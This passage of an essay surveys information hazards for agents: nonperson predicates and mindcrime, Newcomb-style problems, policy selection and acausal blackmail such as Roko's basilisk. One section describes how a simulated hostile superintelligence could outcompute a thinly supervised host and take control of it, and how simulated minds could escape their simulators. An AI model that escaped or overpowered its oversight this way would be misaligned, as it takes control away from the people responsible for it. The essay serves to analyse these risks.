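A language model writing in a particular person's voice predicts that person's words far better than a formula could, without copying their brain. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't settle this case, because the model has learned from vast amounts of text in which people describe their experiences, and may produce the same descriptions for different reasons. Hammond (2026) argues in *Time to take AI consciousness seriously* that Claude and ChatGPT have subjective experiences. According to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), current systems can be moral patients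 only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems satisfy them in some way that isn't obvious. It is also unclear who would have the experiences. Anthropic's proposed "persona selection model" explains an AI assistant's behaviour by the character the language model is playing, but leaves open whether anything outside the character has aims of its own.

### A test that may err in only one direction

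Yudkowsky proposes a safeguard called a nonperson predicate, a test that an AI would apply to a program before running it. The test must return 1 for every program that is a person, and may return 1 or 0 for any other program. A result of 0 therefore means that the program is definitely not a person, while a result of 1 means that it may or may not be one.

If the test flags a harmless weather model, the AI loses a useful forecast or has to find another method, but if it passes a program that is a person, the AI may run that program a trillion times. A test that flags everything meets the definition, but the AI could then run nothing, so a useful test has to approve models of people that are good enough for the task.

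An AI could use several tests to check that a program is not a person, and run any program that at least one test approves. This makes it easier to clear harmless programs, but every test then has to be sound, because a single test that wrongly approves a person is enough to let the AI run it. The AI could still reason in general terms about a model that no test approves. One commenter noted, and Yudkowsky agreed, that the test bans ways of considering a hypothesis but not the hypothesis itself.

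Yudkowsky had no useful test to offer in 2008. In principle, designers only need to recognise some programs that are not conscious, which doesn't require a full theory of consciousness. But he suspected that in practice nobody could clear up half of the confusion about consciousness and leave the rest. Arbital describes further obstacles, including that designers can't give blanket approval to models of gravity, because a large enough system of orbiting bodies could work as a computer that runs a person.

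Selection makes the problem worse. Suppose the test recognises nearly every program that is a person but misses a few strange ones. An AI looking for the most accurate model of a human will search among the programs that pass, and the few people among them are likely to be some of the best predictors. A tiny error rate on randomly chosen programs is therefore a poor guide to whether the program the search selects is a person.

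The test is itself a program, and Bogdan Butnaru pointed out in a comment on the Arbital article that it might create a person while analysing a program that would not create one if run directly. Applying the test to itself first doesn't help, because that means running it before knowing that it is safe.

Asking an advanced AI which computations are people could itself be hazardous, because predicting what people would conclude about personhood after a thousand years of thought seems unusually likely to involve detailed models of people. Paul Christiano doubted that this was a serious obstacle. He argued that the AI would only need to predict Yudkowsky's answers to questions such as "Might this be mindcrime?" well enough to approve most useful computations, and that it could avoid the doubtful ones or ask a human. He thought even a primitive grasp of Yudkowsky's views would rule out the worst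 offences. Yudkowsky replied that answering such questions well might be nearly as hard as building a friendly AI, and that a brute-force attempt might simulate trillions of copies of him. He also thought that an AI could record a great deal of what he said in English and still not know how to apply it to computer programs.

Language models can now discuss such questions fluently, and building them didn't require a detailed simulation of Yudkowsky. This supports Christiano's view of how much modelling an answer takes. It doesn't show whether the answers would be right about an unfamiliar program, which is the harder part of Yudkowsky's objection.

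### When the harm exceeds the gain

Suppose an agent wants to know how a city will respond to a new policy, and can find out by running detailed models of its residents. Let n be the number of models, p the probability that each one is sentient, h the harm done to each sentient one, and G the gain from a better prediction, in the same units as h. The expected value of the exercise is

G − p · n · h,

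which is negative once n is larger than G / (p · h).

Let h be 1 and G be 1,000, so that the prediction is worth as much as sparing 1,000 simulated people. If each model has one chance in 1,000 of being sentient, the expected harm equals the gain at a million models. If the chance is one in a million, they are equal at a billion models, or a thousand versions of each person in a city of a million.

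In practice the agent would learn more from the first few thousand models than from the last few thousand. Suppose the gain is 1,000 · (1 − 1/√n) and the chance is again one in 1,000. The best number of models is then about 6,300, with a gain of 987 and an expected harm of 6. With a million models, the gain is 999 and the expected harm is 1,000, so the net value is −1. The agent can get nearly all the benefit with less than 1% of the models.

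Mindcrime is the clearest example of a process hazard because running the models does the harm. An agent that regrets running a million models and deletes the forecast unread gives up the gain of 999 without undoing that harm. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which applies only to free information, because the forecast was not free, just as Costello's test of his match was not. The same forecast would be worth 999 if somebody else supplied it without running the models.

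The figures apply only to an agent that cares about simulated people. An agent that doesn't will count no loss however many models it runs, even though the people in them will suffer just as much.

If the million models all have the same design, they are probably all sentient or all not. The expected harm is still 1,000, but it now comes from a 0.1% chance of a million victims, with a 99.9% chance of no harm. If the agent runs the models only when a reliable nonperson predicate approves the design, the expected value rises from −1 to 998. Even if the predicate had one chance in ten of approving a sentient design, the expected value would still be about 898. But with a trillion models, the expected value would turn negative if the predicate approved a sentient design more than about once in a million times. By this calculation, Yudkowsky's demand that the predicate never pass a person is stricter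 than necessary for a small search, but close to what is needed for a vast one.

A large enough gain can outweigh any of these harms. One participant in *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, would count an AI as a qualified success even if it committed mindcrime until it matured and stopped. Fixing the fault first might take so long that somebody else would build a worse AI. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply and allowed that the future might outweigh the deaths of a few trillion simulated people, but he added that anyone who would balk at killing a million people with a nuclear weapon should balk at this too. Somebody who believes that people have rights that no benefit to others can override would refuse to weigh these harms against the gain.

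To reduce the harm without giving up computation entirely, Arbital suggests storing modelled people instead of deleting them, making sure they are happy, and building AIs that don't model minds in detail. Isolating the computer doesn't help the victims inside it, and may stop anyone else from finding out about them. Bostrom and Shulman think regulators may eventually have to check what happens within an AI's private thoughts. They suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access, report only whether it had found a crime, and then forget the rest.

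### When the simulated mind is hostile

Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* gives further reasons to keep an AI from thinking about alien civilisations, unless its designers are extremely confident that it is robust and shares their values. Besides concluding that aliens are simulating it, the AI might give in to a threat it has only imagined, or simulate a hostile superintelligence in such detail that the simulated mind takes control of the AI.

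This would take a great deal of computing power, because the AI would have to run the hostile mind, not just reason in general terms about what aliens might want. It would also have to find a program for such a mind, perhaps by simulating the evolution of a whole civilisation.

The hostile mind would then need some way to influence its host. The host might act on the mind's advice, which would be an output hazard. Or a software flaw might let the mind alter the host's memory while it ran, which would be a process hazard. Isolation and careful reading can help in both cases.

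The simulated mind must also be clever enough to get past the host's safeguards. It can't use more computing power than the host has, since it is part of the host, but the host may devote very little of that power to supervising it. If the host uses 1% of its computing power on the simulation and 0.1% on supervision, the simulated mind has ten times the computing power of the process supervising it. Jessica Taylor has observed that everything a simulated mind works out is computed on the host's own hardware, but this is reassuring only if the host inspects those computations.

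In Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message*, humanity discovers that it lives in a simulation run by less intelligent aliens. Over millions of years of simulated time, people study the aliens' messages and technology, find weaknesses in their systems and escape. The escape depends on a computer that runs the people fast enough, and on aliens who communicate with them but don't realise what the people are doing. The story clearly illustrates how an escape could happen, but it is not evidence that one is likely.

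Commenting on the Arbital entry, Christiano called the concern "really unconcerning". He wrote that it would matter only if AI development were so slow that letting an AI speculate about aliens was far more effective than anything else its developers were doing. He argued that an AI with that much computing power would surely also be thinking about how to think. It would then need to judge its own robustness accurately, a problem that developers have to solve anyway. He also worried that raising strange concerns on weak grounds would make it harder to persuade researchers of strange concerns that were sound.

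Yudkowsky replied that he had a narrower case in mind, an AI with enough computing power and potential intelligence to be extremely dangerous, but whose designers had given it limited aims so that it used only a fraction of its capability. If such an AI thought deeply about hostile superintelligences, it might come to contain something smaller than itself but without those limits. He agreed that this would not be a high priority to explain to people who already had trouble taking AI risk seriously.

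The reply answers Christiano's second point, since designers may have limited how much this AI reflects on its own thinking. It doesn't show that the AI would ever have a reason to run such a mind in full when a rough description would do. Arbital's case for the precaution is that very little would be lost, because no known task requires an AI with limited aims to think about distant superintelligences. But a capable AI would naturally come to the subject by itself, for example by wondering why nobody has seen any aliens.

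## Computations whose answers the agent is better off not knowing

A calculation that contains no minds and no hostile programs can still be a knowledge hazard. Good's theorem doesn't cover cases in which somebody has predicted the agent's choice and set up the situation based on that prediction. In such cases, even a short program that prints digits of pi can leave the agent worse off.

### Looking into Newcomb's box

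In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. Yesterday a reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

Evidential decision theory rates an act by how well the agent would expect to do if it learned it had chosen that act. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. Causal decision theory counts only what the act causes. The $1,000,000 is already in the box or it isn't, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more either way.

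In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells lets the agent look inside the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. A causalist looks and takes both boxes, as they would have done anyway. An evidentialist who looks will also take both, since only the extra $1,000 is then at stake. But taking both is evidence that the predictor left the opaque box empty. Before looking, the evidentialist therefore expects $101,000 from looking and $900,000 from not looking, and will pay up to $799,000 not to look.

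Good's proof doesn't apply to this agent, because the proof assumes that each possible result has the same probability whether or not the agent looks. The evidentialist thinks the box is 90% likely to be full if they choose without looking and 10% likely if they look first.

Wells doesn't think the evidentialist is right to pay. Evidentialists do end up richer than causalists on average, but so would blue-eyed people if an observer put the million in the box for anyone with blue eyes, however badly they chose. To remove this favouritism, Wells describes a case in which a fair coin determines whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent gets the box whether or not they pay $3,000 for it, so paying is pointless. A predictor turns a light on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects the agent not to pay. The predictor leaves the light off if the box holds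 the bill and the predictor expects the agent to pay. In the other two cases, the predictor sets the light at random. Looking at the light is free, and avoiding it costs $2,000.

Suppose the predictor is never wrong and the light is on. If the agent pays, the predictor expected that, so the box must hold the cheque and the agent is certain to gain $3,000. If the agent takes the box for nothing, the cheque is twice as likely as the bill, and the average gain is about $2,667, so the evidentialist pays. If the light is off, paying loses about $3,667 on average and taking the box for nothing is certain to lose $4,000, so the evidentialist pays again. Because they foresee paying either way, they spend $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, then take the box for nothing and lose $1,000 on average. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box for nothing and gains $1,000 on average. Both have the same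 chance of a cheque, so the evidentialist does worse only because of the $2,000 spent avoiding evidence.

Another kind of agent does better than either in the version with the lid. It looks into the opaque box and takes only that box whatever it sees, so it averages $900,000 without paying a fee. Wells calls this insane, because someone who sees that the box is empty should at least take the $1,000, but many researchers in agent foundations defend a very similar policy.

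### Making an act depend on an answer

Free information can be worth refusing even when nobody is predicting anything. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, imagine glancing at an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions. The viewer can tell the direction only to within one place, so if the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so "even" now looks twice as likely as "odd", although the true number is odd. At even positions the opposite happens. If a bet on either costs 60 cents and pays $1, a viewer who looks first will always buy the losing bet. The viewer can't correct for this because they don't know exactly which three positions the glance left open. Pettigrew's coloured ball raised the same problem of overlapping messages, but here ordinary eyesight causes it.

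Their other case concerns attitudes to risk. A lottery draws a number from 1 to 100, and a person faces two separate choices:

| | Number is 1 | 2 to 11 | 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, option A | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| First choice, option B | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Second choice, option C | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, option D | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

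Most people prefer A to B, but prefer D, the certain million, to C. Suppose they can find out for free whether the number is above 11. If it is, the two options in each choice pay the same. If it isn't, the two choices become identical, so people will pick either the gamble in both or the certain million in both. In one of the choices, the information can therefore only move them towards the option they originally rejected. This pattern of preferences violates expected utility theory, but some decision theorists think it is rational, and on their view it can be rational to refuse the information. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* reaches a similar conclusion about agents that maximise expected utility but aren't certain how they will update.

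Ahmed and Salow propose replacing "look before you leap" with the advice to make one's act depend on the true answer to a question, whenever that is free. Somebody betting on a coin that may be biased could program a computer to bet one way if the coin is made of a certain metal and the other way if it isn't, without ever learning the metal. Some rules ignore the answer, such as always betting on heads, so the best rule is at least as good as the best single bet. Learning the answer and then choosing usually means following the best rule. It doesn't for the viewer of the clock, who never learns exactly what the glance revealed, or for the lottery player, whose choice after looking would differ from the instructions they would have given a computer beforehand.

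This advice also helps an evidentialist facing Newcomb's problem, provided that the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent ends up with. The evidentialist loses the money only by looking inside and then choosing again. If a machine can look instead and act on instructions given beforehand, the evidentialist will tell it to take one box whatever it sees, and so has no reason to pay to keep the box closed.

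### When others know what the agent knows

In a game, information can hurt a player because of how the other players react to it. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, works through an example by Martin Osborne. The world is in one of two equally likely states. Ann can trust Bob or protect herself. Bob can play safe or guess the state. With one choice of the numbers in Osborne's game, the payoffs are as follows, Ann's first:

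| | Bob plays safe | Bob guesses right | Bob guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann trusts Bob | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Ann protects herself | 1, 1 | 1, 1.5 | 1, 0 |

If neither Ann nor Bob knows the state, Bob does better on average by playing safe, so Ann trusts him and each gets 2. If Bob learns the state and Ann knows that he has, she can foresee that he will guess correctly, so she protects herself and Bob gets 1.5, a loss of 0.5. If he learned the state in secret, Ann would still trust him and he would get 3, a gain of 1.

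Wheeler compares this to George Akerlof's analysis of the used-car market. Buyers who know that the dealer can tell good cars from bad may refuse to buy at all. Dealers have solved this with warranties, but making dealers as ignorant as their customers would in principle also help. If the state of the world in Osborne's game were a mathematical fact, Bob could learn it by calculating, and Ann would only need to know that he had a fast enough computer.

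### An agent that simulates its predictor

An agent with enough computing power may be able to find out what is in Newcomb's opaque box without opening it. Gary Drescher described such a case, known as Agent Simulates Predictor. The predictor isn't powerful enough to simulate the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much the agent can compute. The agent, however, can simulate the predictor in full.

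Drescher's agent uses updateless decision theory, a logical decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. The agent therefore treats the prediction in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem as following from its choice, so it takes one box and gets the million, but it goes wrong in Drescher's version.

1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns what it predicted.
2. The prediction now has a probability of 1. It stays at 1 whichever choice the agent supposes it will make.
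3. With the contents of the box fixed, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor knows that the agent will reason in this way. It can therefore tell, without simulating anything, that the agent will take both boxes, and it leaves the opaque box empty.

The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent leaves with $1,000. A weaker agent can't run this simulation. As far as it can tell, the prediction is still correlated with its choice, so it compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. The predictor foresees this too, and the weaker agent gets the million. For the stronger agent, a free and accurate simulation is worth minus $999,000. Skipping the simulation would help only if the predictor expected the agent to skip it.

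Vladimir Slepnev built a formal model of the problem in which the agent and the predictor are both programs that search for proofs. The model uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, and ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory. ZFC can prove that everything PA proves is true. The predictor fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent will take one box. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and takes the first action for which it finds one. If it finds none, it takes both boxes.

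The outcome depends on which proof systems the agent and the predictor use. Suppose the agent uses ZFC and the predictor uses PA. The agent can prove that it takes one box exactly when the predictor finds a proof that it does, and therefore that taking one box yields $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent will find no proof that either choice yields $1,001,000, so it takes one box. Its search is finite, so PA can confirm the result step by step, and the predictor fills the box.

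In Slepnev's model, the predictor uses ZFC but considers only fairly short proofs, while the agent uses PA and has time for much longer ones. The agent can trace the predictor's whole search and so prove whether the box is full. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and takes both. If the box is empty, the best result it can prove is $1,000 for taking both, so it still takes both. This reasoning is short enough for the predictor to find, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

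The two versions differ in the agent's grounds for trusting the predictor as well as in computing power. PA can't prove that ZFC is reliable, and one could argue that an agent without such grounds is right to take both boxes. Slepnev's model therefore doesn't cleanly show that more computing power hurts the agent.

A different objection is that the problem is unfair. No decision theory can do well if somebody rewards only agents that choose the first option in alphabetical order. Defenders of one-boxing usually reply that the payoff in Newcomb's problem depends only on what the agent chooses, not on how it decides. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a Fair Problem* points out that this reply is harder to give here, since the predictor succeeds only if the agent's way of reasoning is simple enough to understand. Slepnev agreed in the discussion that the problem doesn't seem fair in spirit and that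 it fits none of the three classes of fair problem he had defined. Dai saw little use in a definition of fairness that excludes it, arguing that a decision theory should do well on the problems an agent will meet and that this one resembles real bargaining.

Another participant described a repeated version that looks fair. The agent and predictor face the problem many times, and both know what happened in every earlier round. The predictor learns from the agent's record, so only the agent's behaviour matters. Fairness affects whether the agent deserves blame for its loss, but the simulation costs it $999,000 either way.

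The predictor doesn't need to be very accurate, either. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box has the higher average payoff if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, suggest that an AI system's programmers might know its workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

### Paying up over a digit of pi

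The harmful fact can also be unrelated to anyone's prediction. In counterfactual mugging, a trustworthy predictor tosses a coin. If it lands one way, the predictor asks the agent for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands the other way, the predictor gives the agent $1,000, but only if it judges that the agent would have paid the $100. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) replaces the coin with a digit of pi and uses a $10,000 prize.

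Suppose the predictor asks for the $100 if the trillionth digit is even and considers giving the $1,000 if it is odd. The agent hasn't computed the digit and thinks each parity equally likely. If it commits itself to paying, it can expect

½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450.

If the agent computes the digit and then does whatever looks best, its expected gain is zero. If the digit is even, the agent will see that it gains nothing by paying, and will refuse. If the digit is odd, the predictor will know that the agent would have refused, and will keep the prize. The computation is therefore worth minus $450. With these amounts, committing to pay is better as long as the predictor is right more than 55% of the time.

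The same digit can be worth computing for another purpose. If somebody offers $100 for a correct guess at its parity, a blind guess is worth $50 on average and a computed answer is worth $100. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) suggests that an agent with the right decision theory would compute the digit for a straight bet, but would pay without computing it in the mugging. If an agent can't bind itself in advance and has to decide whether to compute the digit before it knows which offer is coming, it should do so only if the chance of a mugging is below one in ten.

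The notes also include an example that shows how strange the commitment is. A weak agent that can't compute the digit has to write a powerful program to face the mugging for it. The agent will want a program that pays. To that program, it may be as obvious that the digit is even as that 1 = 1, yet it must still hand over $100 for the sake of a world it knows is mathematically impossible.

Some critics doubt that the problem is well defined. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even. *Should Logical Probabilities Be Updateless Too* includes the objection that there may be no answer, because an agent that checked the digit would have found that it was odd. Nesov's predictor avoids this problem by taking a copy of the agent's program, replacing the step that computes the parity with the fixed answer "even", and running the rest.

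In the comments on Nesov's post, Dai asked how this would work for a fact such as whether 1 is even, which affects almost everything an agent knows. He argued that the result would depend on arbitrary details of the predictor's program, and that any agent that knew those details would rewrite itself to get the prize. Nesov thought that editing such a basic fact would be much harder but not different in principle. Dai later suggested a simpler reason to pay. An agent that calculates "even" can't tell whether it is the original or the edited copy, so it doesn't really know the parity. This makes the mugging well defined if the predictor actually edits and runs a copy, but it helps less if the predictor just has a good general idea of how the agent behaves.

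### Choosing the rule before finishing the thinking

An agent that has firmly committed to paying can compute the digit without losing anything. Soares and Fallenstein call this policy selection. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible observation, and the agent picks the policy that looks best before it observes anything. One available policy is to do whatever looks best after each observation, so an agent gives up nothing by choosing among policies. The idea is similar to Ahmed and Salow's advice, but adds a predictor.

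Calculation makes this harder because finding the best policy also takes calculation, which may reveal the fact that the policy was supposed to handle. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes a compromise that uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses its rough probabilities to estimate the value of various policies. Each policy is a program that turns the inductor's later, better probabilities into an action. The agent picks the policy with the highest estimate, runs the inductor for much longer, and applies the policy to the result.

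In the mugging, the agent considers the digit about equally likely to be odd or even after the brief run, so a policy of paying looks worth $450 and the agent adopts it. The policy still applies when the longer run shows that the digit is even.

The method also gets the million in Agent Simulates Predictor. Demski explains why in a reply to the forum question *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?* An agent that has thought only a little can decide that, if it later finds a proof that the predictor expects it to take both boxes, it will take one box and so make the proof's conclusion false. Adopting this rule makes the predictor less likely to find such a proof. An agent that has already found the proof sees the prediction as a fact it cannot change. Demski advises thinking for as long as resources allow, but deciding early how to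 use the conclusions.

The first run must be short enough for the predictor to reproduce, so that the predictor can foresee the chosen policy. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take one box, the agent can even take both boxes slightly less than 5% of the time. Trust is no longer a separate issue in this version, because a logical inductor that runs long enough learns to rely on stronger proof systems.

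Demski is fairly sure that policy selection fails on a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and crossing deliberately is safe. But the agent sometimes acts at random to learn what its actions lead to, and a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses as one of these experiments. If the agent starts out believing that crossing is dangerous, it will cross only as an experiment, and every explosion will confirm its belief.

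The agent fails even if it starts with the right belief. If it could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only as an experiment, so crossing really would lead to an explosion. The agent can follow this argument, so it can prove that if "crossing leads to an explosion" is provable, then it is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that a system able to prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion, and from then on it stays on its own side. A shorter first run delays the proof, but the agent will eventually find it as long as the first run grows with the agent's computing power. Before finding the proof, the agent could cross safely. Demski only sketches this argument and had not checked every detail.

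Demski calls policy selection a dirty trick even where it works, because it depends on carefully choosing the length of the first run, and there is no principled way to do that. Suppose the digit of pi takes ten minutes to compute, and the predictor's reasoning takes ten seconds. With a first run of one minute, the agent handles the mugging well but has already discovered the prediction, so it takes both boxes. With a first run of five seconds, it can get both problems right, but only if five seconds is enough to understand them. Logical inductors guarantee almost nothing about the quality of their early probabilities, so an agent that commits to a policy too soon may choose an absurd one.

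One reader asked whether an even shorter run could decide how to use the first one. The agent would then have to choose the length of that shorter run, which is Savage's regress again. Another reader compared the risk of an AI choosing its policy too early, which might give influence over it to beings that we don't think exist, with the risk of choosing too late, which might forfeit chances to cooperate.

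### Can an agent learn everything and still keep its commitments?

Martín Soto, who had worked on the problem with Demski, argued in 2024 that the trade-off is fundamental, because any fact might be useful to an agent in some situations and weaken its strategic position in others. An agent that knows the trillionth digit of pi can answer more questions, but it may stop caring about the world in which the digit has the other parity, and so lose the $450.

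Soto argues that learning everything and then deciding which facts to use doesn't solve the problem. If the procedure for deciding depends on those facts, they already influence what the agent does, and the strategic advantage of not knowing them is lost. If it doesn't, the agent is just following a policy that it could have chosen without them.

Soto allows an exception for an agent that knows which situations it will face. If it expects precisely this mugging, it can commit to paying there and learn the digit for use everywhere else. If it expects to need the digit only for a question on a quiz show, it can plan to compute it on the day, answer, and forget it. But agents seldom know which situations they will face or which facts they will discover. A policy that covers everything is also impossibly large. Even ten yes-or-no observations require 2¹⁰, or 1,024, entries. If each entry is a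 choice between two actions, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies, a number with 309 digits, and a predictor might respond differently to each. Any calculation that narrows them down will produce intermediate results that the policy doesn't cover.

Yudkowsky disagreed with Soto's account. He argued in a comment that an updateless agent responds to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted, so it has no reason to avoid information unless somebody specifically punishes it for learning. He thinks anyone who did that would lose by it. Osborne's game partly supports him. Ann protects herself because Bob will exploit what he knows. Bob's knowledge would do no harm if he could visibly commit to playing safe whatever he learned, because Ann would then trust him and both would get 2 again.

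Yudkowsky's answer works well when the earlier self had a clear preference, as in the mugging, where anyone can work out the $450 without knowing the digit. Soto's worry is more serious when the earlier self had never considered the situation, or had thought about it for only three seconds, because its wishes may then be unclear or foolish. An agent that tries to work out what its earlier self would have wanted after more thought has to do that thinking now, which brings back the original difficulty.

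Others reject different parts of this view. Daniel Herrmann thinks agents should update on everything and stop reasoning about what they would have done in other worlds. Such an agent has no reason to pay once it knows that the digit is even. When Soto wrote, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor had unpublished results suggesting that good updateless policies are not very hard to compute and do well in the long run. The results depend on the assumption that the world contains few facts that are harmful to learn.

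Nobody knows how common such facts are. Soto thinks agents may come to recognise whole subjects that are usually safe to learn about. He is less hopeful about contests in which each side gains by committing first (the subject of "Threats that work only on an agent that thinks about them"). In such a contest, an agent may have to guess, without much thought, whether it is safe to keep thinking.

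## Threats that work only on an agent that thinks about them

A blackmailer normally has to tell the victim what will happen if they refuse. In acausal blackmail, the threatener never makes contact. It adopts a policy of harming those who don't do what it wants, and relies on its victims to work out the policy. The policy can't influence someone who never thinks about the threatener, so the threatener gains nothing by applying it to them. Working out the policy is therefore a knowledge hazard for a victim who would give in.

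*Roko's basilisk*, an article on the community blog LessWrong, describes the idea with two agents separated in time. Alice lives now, and Bob is a program that nobody has written yet. Bob will do things Alice likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. If Alice is certain that Bob will exist and knows exactly what his code will be, she seems to have a reason to leave him the money, even though he can't ask for it yet.

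The threat works only if four premises hold.

1. The victim can model the threatener well enough to know its policy.
2. The threatener's policy depends on how the victim would respond, so the threatener must be able to model the victim too.
3. Carrying out the threat is worth what it costs the threatener.
4. The victim gives in.

Whether the third premise holds depends on Bob's decision theory. By the time he runs, Alice has either paid or not, and harming her would use up resources without changing that. If Bob followed causal decision theory, he wouldn't harm her, and Alice could tell this from his code. If he followed a logical decision theory, he might carry out the threat, because he would choose as if he were also choosing what Alice finds when she models him. The same reasoning lets two agents that follow a logical decision theory cooperate where causal agents would betray each other,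 so an agent that can commit to cooperating in this way can also commit to a threat.

### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument about a future superintelligence that does what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer. Such an AI would want people to create it as soon as possible. Roko suggested that it might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about risks to humanity's survival but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. It would single out people who had thought about the argument, since they would be better able to simulate it. Roko offered this as a reason not to build an AI of that kind. The argument is called a "basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing it was supposed to put people in danger.

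Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, answered with an angry comment, which *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* dates to 24 July. He wrote that such blackmailers could have a motive to carry out their threats only if someone thought about them in enough detail. He then deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, which drew far more attention to it. The main account of the argument was on another site, RationalWiki, whose editors assumed that LessWrong's users believed it. In 2014 *Slate* called the argument the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that LessWrong's users had not generally accepted it.

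Yudkowsky later said he had never thought Roko's version was right. He had worried that somebody might find a variant that worked, and he saw no benefit to anyone in reading about the idea. According to Roko, one person at the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, had terrible nightmares about it. The idea can cause real harm of this kind even if no blackmailer exists.

The argument fails most clearly on its first premise. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody, himself included, knew enough to make themselves vulnerable to this sort of blackmail, even if they tried. Roko's AI would also do best if people believed the threat and the AI never used any resources to carry it out. Someone who can't check whether the AI is bluffing has little reason to give in.

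*Who's afraid of acausal trades?*, an essay from March 2026, is more optimistic about how much agents can learn about each other without contact. In one example, a student of history discovers that a vanished civilisation cared a great deal about having apples in particular places and would give to charity in return. The student places an apple, hoping that the civilisation's descendants will donate. The essay adds that digital minds may often deal with copies of themselves, which they can model very well. Commenters replied that anyone reasoning about the whole universe faces a vast number of possible partners who want conflicting things. The same reply works against Roko's argument, because an AI that punishes people for donating is as easy to imagine as one that punishes them for not donating, and a person who can't tell which is likelier has no reason to obey either. The reply doesn't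 protect a program that faces a near-copy of itself, because both sides know whom they are dealing with.

### Refusing as a policy

Even a victim who understands the threatener perfectly can escape by being known to refuse. Suppose that giving in costs the victim 5 and gains the threatener 9, while carrying out the threat costs the threatener 1 and the victim 100. If the victim gives in with probability q, adopting the threat is worth

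9q − (1 − q) = 10q − 1

to the threatener, which is positive only if q is above 10%. A threatener that expects refusal would lose by threatening, so it doesn't, and the victim loses nothing. A victim who would give in attracts the threat and loses 5. Once somebody has made the threat, refusing is much the worse response, at 100 against 5. The advantage of refusing comes entirely from the threats that nobody makes.

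Thinking about the threatener therefore harms only a victim who gives in. That victim loses 5 by working out the policy and nothing by never considering it. A victim known to refuse loses nothing either way. Yudkowsky's 2010 comment described an obvious equilibrium in which agents accept every beneficial acausal trade and ignore all acausal blackmail.

Soares and Fallenstein discuss a blackmailer who releases a computer virus only after predicting that the victim will pay to stop it. Under causal decision theory, the victim should pay once the virus is out, but anyone building an agent should build one that refuses. Soares and Fallenstein use the case to argue for policy selection.

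Derek Parfit reached part of this conclusion in 1984 and rejected the rest. He imagined two people on an island who can read each other's intentions. One has a bomb, always carries out threats, and has used them to enslave the other. The slave gets free by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats. One day the bomb's owner forgets about the change and threatens to blow up the island over a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to acquire the disposition to ignore threats but irrational to act on it over the coconut. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that if it is rational to bind oneself to an action, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. The disagreement matters for victims who can't change their own dispositions, because one who shares Parfit's view will foresee giving in, and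 so will the threatener.

*Functional Decision Theory* also argues that agents who follow the theory don't need to avoid information, and Yudkowsky later argued the same in reply to Soto. That information would include thoughts about blackmailers.

### A letter about termites

The paper tests decision theories on a case called XOR blackmail, named after the logical operation that means "exactly one of the two". An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter, which explains the whole arrangement, only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't.

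On reading it, the agent knows that if she pays she has no termites, and that if she refuses she does. Evidential decision theory compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and advises her to pay. But paying doesn't get rid of termites. Suppose the chance of termites is 10%. An agent who would pay receives the letter whenever her house is sound, so her average loss is

0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900.

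An agent who would refuse receives the letter only when her house has termites, and loses $100,000 on average. An evidentialist who foresees this will pay up to $900 to have someone destroy her mail unread.

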